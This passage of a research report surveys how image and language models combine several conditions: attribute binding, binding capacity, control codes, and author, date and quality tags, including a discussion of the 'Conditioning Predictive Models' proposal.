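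Other systems, like Parti, generate the picture token by token. In the GenEval scores that Liu, Liu and colleagues list for prompts with two coloured objects, Emu3 gets 21%, GPT-4o 61% and Janus-Pro 66%. The flow matching models FLUX.1-dev and SANA-1.5 get 45% and 65%, so generating images token by token doesn't guarantee better binding. The ranking also changes with the benchmark. On T2I-CompBench++, Emu3 scores 0.79 for colour and Janus-Pro 0.51. Many of these numbers come from the models' own papers, and differences in how each team prepared its prompts could explain some of the disagreement.

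Kamath and colleagues point out that developers have published few details of how their systems rewrite prompts. Gemini's lack of response to rewriting could mean that it already does something similar internally, or equally that a fuller description doesn't fix its remaining errors, which are mostly in counts and positions. Rewriting prompts outside the system still helps at least one closed system of 2026, GPT-Image-2.5, as its GenOlympiad result showed.

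The source of an improvement is hardest to identify in systems that plan, check and retry, such as EPIC. A model that succeeds on one try in five will produce at least one correct image in 13 tries about 94% of the time, if the tries are independent. With a reliable judge to pick that image, retrying alone could account for a very large gain, so a fair test of planning has to give the model the same number of tries without a plan.

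## Combined conditions in text models

Language models have to bind attributes too. After reading that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model should answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives. Tests like this resemble the cube and sphere example, because the model can confuse the two people. Other researchers have measured how well tags placed before a text control what follows, which is closer to the blue panda example.

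### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how LLaMA-30b keeps Alice and Bob apart. They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same binding ID, an internal label that depends on the pair's place in the list and not on the names in it. The label is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word. For an attribute $a$ in pair $k$, this gives

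$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

and entities work the same way. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his.

To test this, they averaged the vectors of many countries in second place and subtracted the average for countries in first place. The countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the two IDs. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should exchange the IDs and make the model assign each country to the wrong person. As predicted, accuracy measured against the original text fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Exchanging the people's IDs as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and using random vectors of the same length barely changed it.

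The experiment deliberately produces the same kind of swap as Stable Diffusion's white bench and brown building. The IDs also carry over between tasks. IDs measured on a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on a task with three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33%. IDs from a task with longer, biographical attributes gave only 47%, and one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

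A 2023 model binds two or three pairs almost perfectly. CLIP's two encoders also record the binding, but in directions that aren't aligned with each other. A language model writes and reads its binding IDs within one network, and it is trained to predict the next word, which often depends on the binding.

### Longer lists

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that a small part of the model's internal state encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that changing this part changes which attribute the model retrieves. Order works well as a label for two pairs but less well for twenty.

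Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of statements like "Ann loves pie". They copied the internal state at the last word of one prompt into another, and designed the pairs of prompts so that each way of finding the answer would lead to a different word. In a list of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied on position for groups at the beginning and end, but position explained only about 20% of its answers for groups in the middle. Many of its other answers came from near the right position, as if the model represented position only roughly.

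Two other mechanisms compensate. One searches for the group that contains the word in the question, and the other follows a pointer to the answer word. The pointer is necessary because, as in CLIP's text encoder, a word's representation can't reflect later words, so in "Tim loves tea" the representation of "Tim" can't contain "tea". A formula that combined all three mechanisms reproduced Gemma's next-word probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, against 0.44 for position alone. These similarities don't measure how often the model's answers are right.

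More recently, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured accuracy in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. They gave 30 open models lists of $K$ pairs, each assigning a task to an entity, and then asked for one entity's task. They define capacity as the smallest $K$ at which recall falls below the midpoint between the model's recall on a single pair and chance (4%).

Capacity ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, and 24 was the most the test could measure. Models with training recipes from before 2023, such as Pythia and OPT, had a median of 3, while newer ones such as Qwen2.5 and Mistral had a median of 16. Size alone made little difference for Pythia, which stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5's capacity rose from 3 to 10 to 24 pairs, then fell to 16, as the model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

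A second, finer measurement on models of up to 3 billion parameters gave different results. Capacity grew roughly as the 0.82 power of the parameter count, so a model ten times larger could hold about 6.6 times as many pairs, and the recipe made no detectable difference. But only three of the eleven models in that fit were recent. The two measurements are also inconsistent for GPT-2, which has a capacity of 3 in one and fails on even a single pair in the other.

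A capacity of 16 doesn't mean that a model reliably remembers 16 pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha fit the decline with a smooth curve, which can be written as

$$r(K) = \frac{1}{1 + (K/K_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $r$ is the share of single-pair performance that remains, $K_{50}$ is the midpoint and $\beta$ is the steepness. The fitted values of $\beta$ lie between 0.5 and 1.8. With a midpoint of 16 and $\beta = 1$, a model keeps 90% of its performance only up to about two pairs, and with $\beta = 1.8$ up to nearly five. (The fit is least exact at such small loads, so these are rough figures.)

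In the older models, recall collapses as pairs are added. If a model recalls a single pair 95% of the time, which is typical of the models in the finer measurement, it would recall three independent pairs together 86% of the time. At a capacity of 3, however, it gets a randomly chosen one of the three right only about half the time, so it gets all three right at most about half the time. Adding pairs makes each pair harder to recall, much as adding elements seemed to make each element harder to draw in GenEval 2. All of these models are small by current standards, and the newer recipes already do much better.

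### Bindings that go unused

Larger models can fail on two pairs if the sentence is awkward enough. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) use the example "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." When asked what Bob prepares, a model should answer "drinks". Such sentences are difficult because the model has to attach both "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" to the same word, "food". Open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored near chance on them, and GPT-4o also did poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well.

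Bogdan and Lindsey looked for the cause in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. They gave it descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes to predict the traits from its internal state. While the model was reading about one character, the probes could also recover the previous character's trait, from a nearly separate set of directions. The model used this second record to determine who came after whom and whether two neighbours had conflicting traits. It didn't use the record to answer direct questions like "What is the tall entity's name?", even though, as with CLIP, a probe could find the answer.

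Tasks in which the facts keep changing are harder still. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports a baseline result of 47.3% on Entity Tracking, which asks what each of several boxes contains after a series of moves. About a quarter of the errors gave earlier contents of the right box, so the model had failed to update a binding that was once correct. On a test that requires following one chain of variable assignments among several, baseline recall was 36.7%, and 99.5% of the failures included values from a wrong chain, which is close to leakage.

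Confusing two entities matters more when a model can act. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested models that operate calendars, documents and email. Models from every family sometimes acted on the wrong entity, such as by emailing the wrong Alex, though none chose the wrong tool. Some tasks were deliberately ambiguous, such as a request to delete an old launch plan when there were several, and in those cases the mistake was acting without asking.

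### Control codes

CTRL (2019) is a language model trained with 55 control codes, which are tags that come before a text and describe it in some way, such as by its kind or source. Giving CTRL several codes in a row is joint conditioning, and giving it a new combination of codes tests recombination.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, tested this on everyday dialogues in which every reply has an emotion and a dialogue act, such as informing or asking. They trained models on 18 combinations of the two and tested them on six others. Their model, DCG, converts the attribute words into prompt vectors through one shared layer. Its training adds a loss that falls when the correct reply is more probable under the right combination than under wrong ones. Like the loss Han and colleagues used with ConPair, it contrasts correct pairings with similar wrong ones.

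The figures are the percentages of replies that independent classifiers judged to match each attribute. DCG's figures for seen combinations come from adding its reported drops back to its scores on unseen combinations.

| Model | Emotion, seen | Emotion, unseen | Act, seen | Act, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 71.27 | 67.34 | 43.15 | 33.50 |
| DCG | 71.07 | 70.66 | 39.09 | 38.98 |
| DialoGPT, no control | | 50.36 | | 27.82 |

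CTRL loses nearly four points on emotion and nearly ten on act, while DCG loses less than half a point on either. But DCG starts four points below CTRL on act, which explains part of its smaller loss there. The last row shows that on unseen combinations, CTRL gets the act right only about six points more often than a model that receives no codes.

One attribute can also weaken control over another. CatPrompt, a method in the same comparison, trains a separate prompt for each attribute and joins them at test time. When Zeng and colleagues plotted the joined prompts, all 24 combinations fell into four clusters, one for each act, with little separation by emotion. They conclude that the model attends only to the attribute that comes last. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because CatPrompt's replies still had the right emotion 61% of the time, compared with 50% without control.

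Zeng and colleagues score each attribute separately, so these results don't show whether the rate of getting both right drops sharply. One attribute is right 67.34% of the time and the other 33.50%, so both could be right together anywhere from about 1% to 33.5% of the time. If the two were independent, the figure would be 23%. The classifiers used for scoring are also imperfect, correlating with human judgements at only 0.52 for emotion and 0.39 for act.

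### CompMCTG

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, argue that tests with randomly chosen unseen combinations make models look better than they are. Their benchmark, CompMCTG, uses four collections of reviews with two to four attributes each, including sentiment, topic and tense, and 8 to 40 combinations. It has three settings:

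- Hold-Out removes one combination at a time from training.
- ACD removes half of them, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in training differ as much as possible from those in the test.
- Few-Shot keeps as few combinations as it can while every single attribute still appears.

The table gives average accuracy per attribute, in per cent, on seen and then unseen combinations.

| Method | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
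|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| Distribution-Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
| LLaMA-2, five examples | 62.6 → 40.8 | 63.0 → 42.1 | 62.8 → 43.0 |
| ChatGPT, five examples | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

DCG's advantage over CTRL disappears in this test. When trained on few combinations, DCG loses almost 20 points and CTRL loses 12. This agrees with the experiments on coloured shapes, where covering more combinations mattered more than having more examples of each.

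Distribution-Lens learns each attribute separately and then looks for texts that satisfy all of them. It still loses about 30 points on combinations that did not occur in training, even in the easiest setting, probably because the attributes are correlated in the training data. If most of the positive reviews in training are about hotels, a module for "positive" will also learn something about hotels.

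Zhong and colleagues have a similar explanation for the models that learn all the attributes together. If a model is trained on positive reviews about sport only in the past tense, it represents "positive, sport, present" almost like the past-tense combination, and so writes in the past tense. This closely resembles the concept memorization that Park and colleagues observed with circles. Zhong and colleagues' remedy tests each training update on recombined attributes before applying it. It raised accuracy on unseen combinations in nearly every case, but by 3.6 points at most.

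### Checking the product

The remaining study does report joint success. Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, asked for two things at once: a topic and a length for news articles, or a sentiment and a length for reviews. They compared two families of methods, both built on the small version of GPT-2. PrefixLM reads the attributes before the text, like CTRL. FUDGE leaves the language model alone and multiplies its word probabilities by the verdicts of classifiers that judge the text so far:

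$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) \prod_k P(a_k \mid x_{1:i})$$

This is a form of output composition, with one classifier for each attribute $a_k$. Other versions of FUDGE use yes-or-no classifiers. The versions marked NL take the attributes as an English command instead of category labels, and FUDGE-NL uses a single classifier to predict whether the text fits the whole command.

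The product in this table is the success rate for the topic or sentiment multiplied by the rate for length, in per cent.

| Method | News, product | News, joint | Reviews, product | Reviews, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixLM | 50.7 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 59.0 |
| PrefixLM-NL | 63.2 | 61.2 | 58.5 | 54.7 |
| FUDGE | 92.6 | 88.0 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| FUDGE-Binary | 93.9 | 91.8 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| FUDGE-NL | 93.8 | 91.4 | 75.3 | 64.0 |

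In seven of the ten cases, the joint rate is at most five points below the product of the separate rates, so the errors mostly compound, with a small added penalty. Only FUDGE-NL on reviews falls clearly below the product. PrefixLM on news is reported to meet both conditions 57.4% of the time but the length condition only 55.9% of the time, so one of these figures must be wrong. The separate rates were measured on texts generated under both conditions, so their product is probably too low, as it was for GenEval 2.

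To test unseen combinations, Zhang and colleagues removed the length from every training command about one topic, such as sport, and then asked for articles on that topic of a given length. PrefixLM-NL's joint rate fell only slightly, from 61.2% to 59.3% on news and from 54.7% to 53.7% on reviews. FUDGE-NL's joint rate fell from 91.4% to 54.8% on news and from 64.0% to 4.6% on reviews, and its text got much worse.

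This test doesn't show that joint conditioning recombines attributes and output composition doesn't. The version of FUDGE that failed isn't really composition, because it uses one classifier to judge both attributes together. The test left out the version with a separate classifier for each attribute, which doesn't need training on the pairs. FUDGE-NL's training may also have made things worse. Its classifier learns from true commands and from false ones made by changing an attribute. If the false commands for this test were made the same way, "a short sports article" could occur only as a false command, and the classifier would learn to reject it. On news, FUDGE-NL ends up only four points behind PrefixLM-NL because it started thirty points ahead.

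The models did much worse on a topic missing from training. PrefixLM-NL wrote on the missing topic 22% of the time, against 97% for topics it had trained on. Adding other news collections to the training raised the 22% to 45%, and raised FUDGE-NL's rate from 4% to 7%. Like the models of simple shapes, these models handle recombination far better than extrapolation.

The control-code results look encouraging for two attributes and mixed for new combinations, but most of the models are small and old. Most are versions of GPT-2 or similar, and only LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT are large. The attributes are also narrow. Most have only a handful of values, which makes it easy to cover most of the combinations in training, and a classifier can usually recognise them from a few words.

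### Long lists of instructions

An assistant may receive a dozen instructions at once, about length, tone and what not to mention. If they all apply to the whole answer, they form a conjunction on one item, as topic and length do. The control-code studies test up to about five conditions, and Zhang and colleagues report joint rates for two, so we can infer little from them about twelve.

The capacity results suggest one way that models could fail on long lists of instructions. To follow an instruction, a model has to retrieve it and then comply with it. With made-up rates of 99% for retrieval and 98% for compliance, and independent errors, compounding error alone would mean that the model follows all of 16 instructions only 62% of the time. If the length of the list also lowered retrieval to 90%, the model would follow all 16 only 13% of the time, although the rates from single-instruction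 tests would still give 62%.

Ravulapalli and Chadha connect their recall measurements to instruction following but don't treat recall as a measure of it. The analogy is also loose, because in their test every task belonged to a different entity, and the model had to pick the right one from a list of similar items. An instruction like "Keep it under 100 words" applies to any question, so the model has nothing to pick out. "Answer Dana in French and Lee in German" is much more like their test, and collapse seems most likely with instructions of that type.

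## What carries over to author, date and quality tags

Unlike an instruction, a tag only describes a document, and a text predictor continues the document to fit that description. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose getting useful work out of language models this way, with AI safety research as their running example. They think it is risky to have a model predict what an AI system would write, so they would give the model evidence that capable humans wrote the text and let it predict the rest.

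They suggest marking every training document with its true date and web address. A user could then ask for a post on a particular forum from a particular year. Ideally the marks would sit at random points in the text, so that a user could stop the model anywhere and have it fill in the date that the text so far implies. They list how such tags would change a model's behaviour as an open question. *The case for predictive models*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, says the ideas "largely failed to gain traction" and partly blames the paper's length.

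### Tags in pretraining

Researchers have also trained models with tags so that the models learn more from the same data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web address of the source before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

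The address also affected the finished model's performance. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of FactMonster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues also invented an address for each test, such as "factquizmaster". This raised the model's average over ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%, while an ordinary model's average barely changed. Half a point from a single training run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a tag value not attached to any training document can work if its parts are familiar.

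The results on quality tags conflict. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training and that quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores do help. When it gave a model both the address and the fine-grained score, the model learned faster early in training, but the two tags had no additive effect, and the model didn't seem to use either one consistently. The tags may have overlapped rather than interfered with each other, since a quality score adds little if the address already shows that a page comes from a scientific journal.

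All these studies measured how well models learn, not whether a text matches its tags. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that training with tags helped on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones, perhaps because a long prompt gives the model more evidence of the source.

### One header, four outcomes

Suppose that developers tag every training document with its author, its date and a quality rating from 1 to 10, and that the newest document is from 2025. A user then starts a document with this header:

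- Author: Ruth Calder
- Date: 2040
- Quality: 12

Calder is an invented essayist who writes about railways. The training data contain 200 of her essays, most of them rated 6 or 7, so her name is well within the training support. No training document has a date after 2025 or a rating above 10, so a header that combines her name with a later date and a higher rating requires the model to extrapolate on both tags. A header with Calder, 2010 and quality 10 only requires it to recombine values that occur in training, even if none of her essays is rated 10.

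Four things could happen with the 2040 header, and each has a counterpart in pictures:

- All three conditions hold, and the essay is one that Calder might write in 2040 and better than anything in the training data. The counterpart is Parti's statue of Lincoln in a polo shirt, on the occasions when it came out right.
- The model drops a condition in favour of the nearest familiar combination, and the result is an ordinary Calder essay from about 2025. In pictures this is concept memorization, or the panda that stays black and white.
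- The essay is a compromise that meets none of the conditions, with a little of Calder's style and a vaguely futuristic setting. The Gaussian centred between its two targets did the same, and so did the dog-shaped cloud.
- A condition holds only on the surface. The essay mentions 2040 but takes the world of 2025 for granted, or it has longer words and neater headings but no better ideas. Parti met a request for a beetle the size of a tank in this way, by shrinking the scene around the beetle.

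The comparison between pictures and headers is this report's own argument. Hubinger and colleagues argue from how language models learn and from small tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while the image studies cover only pictures. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) come near the comparison in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, where they say they expect their results on diffusion models to hold for other conditional generators trained in the standard way, though this still needs testing.

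### Dropped conditions

Language models drop conditions much as image models do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) paired a group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. Seven models wrote 50 statements from the point of view of each person. GPT-4, whose verdicts closely matched human annotators', judged which side each statement supported. The table gives the average percentage of statements that supported the requested opinion.

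| Topic | Opinion alone | With a group that tends to hold it | With a group that tends not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Adding a group that fits the opinion changes almost nothing, while adding one that doesn't fit lowers the score by 6 to 16 points. When the models failed, they often gave the group's stereotypical view, although the prompt asked for the opposite. Such mismatches are common in the survey data behind the study, where 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly tied to the other side.

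The models are old (Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5), but the problem persists. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that its model often turns a persona with conflicting views into one with a single consistent outlook, and attributes this partly to training that penalises contradictions. Still, the requested opinion survived at least three times in four in the table above, so unusual pairs lower the success rate but don't cause the near-total failure seen with the small blue circle.

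For Calder, the model seems most likely to ignore the date. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the model first learned to use the conditions that changed the most pixels. A text predictor's loss adds up errors over words, and Calder's name probably changes the odds of far more words than the date does.

### Compromises

A compromise is mainly a risk of output composition. The text studies above report dropped conditions, but none clearly reports a compromise in a model that received all its tags at once. Output composition might still be useful for the Calder header, because no training document carries all three tags and each separate run needs only one.

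Soiffer and colleagues tested how composition fares when the target is far from the training data. They trained a diffusion model on pairs of numbers. Without a condition, both numbers had variance 1. One condition raised the variance of the first number to 10, and the other did the same for the second. For a product of normal distributions with the same mean, the inverse variances add and subtract, so the first number should end up with

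$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{1} - \frac{1}{1} = \frac{1}{10}$$

which is variance 10 again, and so should the second. The trouble is that pairs in which both numbers are large hardly ever occur in training.

With a model trained on 10,000 samples, the distance between the generated and the correct distribution was 0.39 (0 would be a perfect match). With exact scores in place of learned ones it was 0.11, so most of the error came from the learned scores. The correction that keeps many weighted samples and copies the heaviest, run with 256 samples, raised the distance to 2.82 for the learned model and left it at 0.11 for the exact scores. When the target lay in a region with plenty of training data, the learned model's distance was about 0.07 with or without the correction.

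They saw something similar in pictures of rooms. In the hardest case, 95% of the pictures in the unconditional set showed an empty room and fewer than 2% showed both a couch and a coffee table. A couch and a table never appeared together in the composed pictures, and the furniture came out badly warped. (The evidence here is sample pictures, without counts.)

This affects whether writing several drafts at once and weighting them would help. For the header with 2010 and quality 10, it might well correct a bad compromise. For 2040 and quality 12, the model's probabilities are unreliable, so the drafts its errors favor most would get the largest weights.

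### Dates that hold only on the surface

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's current year in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they had it continue phrases like "In 2035 there". The model should continue with "was" if its current year is 2040 and with "will" if it is 2025. The year at which the past tense stops being more likely is the current year implied by the model's grammar.

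A model can state one year while its grammar implies another. A system prompt that set a different year changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, over 351 target years, but moved the year implied by the grammar to the target in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years moved the grammar to the target in one of eight models, and only for years close to the one the model already had. Editing the weights could shift either year, but each edit left the other nearly unchanged.

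These models learned grammar from their training text, most of which presumably had no date tags. A model trained with tags would see many documents marked 1995 with phrases like "in 2000 there will", and many marked 2005 with "in 2000 there was". It could learn how tense depends on the tag from every year up to 2025, and that relation might still work for 2040. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) gives some support for this, reporting that training with the year as a prefix improved a model's memory for dated facts and the calibration of its predictions about future changes.

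Matching the tense of a future date is easier than matching the content, because a real document from 2040 would take for granted fifteen years of events that are missing from the training data. The data do include texts dated 2040, but these are science fiction. Hubinger and colleagues think that current models, given a future date, mostly write what someone today would write under that date. In their tests, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present. A sister model often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The effect was erratic, since one article could fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100. Hubinger and colleagues also removed an example in which a future date improved the model's answer, after further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

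Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to attaching only true dates. Then no science fiction would carry a 2040 tag, and the model would not learn that the tag means fiction, but it would still have no genuine 2040 documents to learn from.

### Quality that becomes polish

A quality rating reflects the judgement of whoever rated the document. Suppose that the rating is the sum of substance $s$ and polish $p$, that the two vary independently with normal distributions, and that all three quantities count from their averages. The substance to expect at rating $r$ is then

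$$E[s \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_p^2}\, r$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_p$ are the standard deviations of substance and polish. If polish varies twice as much as substance, the fraction is one fifth. A document rated 5 points above average has on average 1 point more substance and 4 points more polish. Higher ratings keep the same proportions, so a request for a 12 mostly buys polish, and a perfect predictor would deliver exactly that.

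High ratings can also reflect luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this problem in models that are given a total reward to reach and then choose actions. When outcomes are partly random, such a model picks actions with a small chance of a very large reward over actions that are better on average. The same might happen with essays that make bold predictions. If the essays whose predictions came true earned top ratings, a request for a top rating would produce bold predictions, most of which would be wrong.

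The strongest evidence that quality can extrapolate comes from the same kind of model. *Decision Transformer* (2021) trained on recordings of games, each labelled with the score that followed, and was then prompted with particular scores. The scores it reached closely tracked the ones requested. In the Atari game Seaquest, it could reach higher scores than any in its data. One plausible reason is that a higher score there takes only more of the same good moves. An essay could similarly beat every training document by combining the evidence of one with the clarity of another, so it is reasonable to hope that a rating of 12 would produce this kind of recombination. The Seaquest result gives no reason to expect a 12 if that requires an idea nobody had before 2025.

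### A different author behind the name

The date and quality tags can also weaken the author tag. Hubinger and colleagues compare requests for an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 and from 2022. Exceptional human players would almost certainly have played the first, and a computer the second. As AI systems improve, a very high quality tag increasingly suggests that an AI wrote the text, and so does a future date.

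Here is how this could work for Calder, with made-up numbers. Suppose that in 2040 only one document in a thousand with a person's name on it really comes from an AI system. Suppose also that one human document in ten million reaches quality 12, while one AI document in a hundred does. The odds that an AI system wrote the document are then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.01}{0.999 \times 0.0000001} \approx 100$$

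to one. At a more modest level, which one human document in a thousand and one AI document in ten would reach, the chance that an AI system wrote it falls to about 9%. The text would carry Calder's name in both cases.

None of the image failures is quite like this one, because here the model combines the conditions correctly and the user gets the wrong writer because the header is improbable. It is also harder to detect than a cube of the wrong color, since nobody can check an essay against what Calder would really have written in 2040. The fill-in tags that Hubinger and colleagues suggest would help a little, because the model could state the most likely author and date of its own finished text. Gao and colleagues' training recipe would not allow this. It leaves the tags out of the loss because predicting them slightly harmed the results, so the model never learns to fill them in.

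### What the image failures predict

The results from image models can be read pessimistically, as a warning of collapse when conditions are combined. The best evidence comes from cases where the attributes belong to a single item, such as the faces that had to combine three attributes, or the women that Park and colleagues' model kept drawing without hats. Text models can fail similarly, as when the reviews stayed in the past tense.

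The tags on a document all describe that document, so the many swapped colours don't strengthen this case. Long prompts don't either, since the shortfall in GenEval 2 began at seven elements and the header has three. The small text models that had to combine a topic with a length mostly came within five points of the product of the separate rates. If a header only recombines familiar values, I expect errors to compound, with an added penalty for unusual pairs, but I don't expect collapse.

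The 2040 header may well fail, but that wouldn't be a collapse, because some of its tags probably have very low success rates even on their own. If the author tag works 95% of the time on its own and the other two work 10% of the time each, multiplying the rates gives a baseline of about 1% for all three together.

Tags may combine better than image prompts do if the image failures came from weak encoders and thin captions. Flux got almost twice as many GenEval 2 prompts fully right after a language model rewrote them, with no change to Flux's weights. A text predictor reads its tags with the same network that writes the text, and the tags are text, like its training data. Soiffer and colleagues also found that composition worked better with one model that had learned all the conditions than with a separate model for each.

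This explains much of the evidence on coloured objects, but not the single-item failures. The toy models of Park and colleagues received exact values, with no text encoder to garble them, and the stronger condition still overrode the weaker one. Language models receive personas directly as text and still drop half of some of them. The two current years described by van Adrichem and colleagues also occur inside text models. Tags may carry as little information as captions, since many web pages have no author or date and a rating reduces a whole document to one number. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, the kind of training objective used for text predictors was also associated with weaker recombination.

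The recombination results best fit the remaining view, that conditions hold in proportion to their training support. Image models got steadily worse on unseen colour pairs as researchers removed more pairs from training, and text models lost more accuracy when trained on fewer combinations. Personas were harder to maintain when they paired a group with an opinion it rarely holds. A combination can have support even if it doesn't appear in the training data exactly. Zeng and colleagues also tested personas made of four or five sentences, with 11,566 combinations in training and 873 new ones in the test. Replies from the tagged model CTRL were consistent with a new persona 78% of the time, against 72% for a model without tags. The gain is small, but almost every combination in that data is rare.

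"In proportion" means very little outside the training support. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) points out that earlier studies of composition left out interpolation and extrapolation, and it studies only interpolation. When Sethi and colleagues tested extrapolation, the circles failed at a sharp cutoff. The general reason, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, is that training does not constrain what a model does with a target far above its data.

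How well a tag works with values outside the training data probably depends on how the model represents those values. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction inside the language model OLMo 2 that links a year to its tense, and they tested it on years from 1000 to 4000. A year like 2040 therefore has a sensible place in the model even without documents from that year. That may not be enough for harder questions, since *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023) found that two of three models did significantly worse on questions about 2020 to 2040 than about earlier periods. There is no similar evidence for a rating of 12 on a scale that stops at 10. The invented web addresses suggest that describing a quality level in familiar words might work better than using an unfamiliar number.

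Developers could also train models to do some of this extrapolation. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024) defines the task of generating one year's documents from those of all earlier years. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on documents in date order, so that the model always predicts text newer than anything it has seen. They warn that the steps in such training would be short, whereas extrapolating from 2025 to 2040 is a long step.

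For quality, they recommend asking for less. A user would try less and less likely requests, measure the results, and stop when they no longer improve. With Calder, that means trying ratings of 7, 8, 9 and 10 and having people read the essays. Once the essays stop improving, a higher rating only makes it more likely that the model is predicting an AI system.
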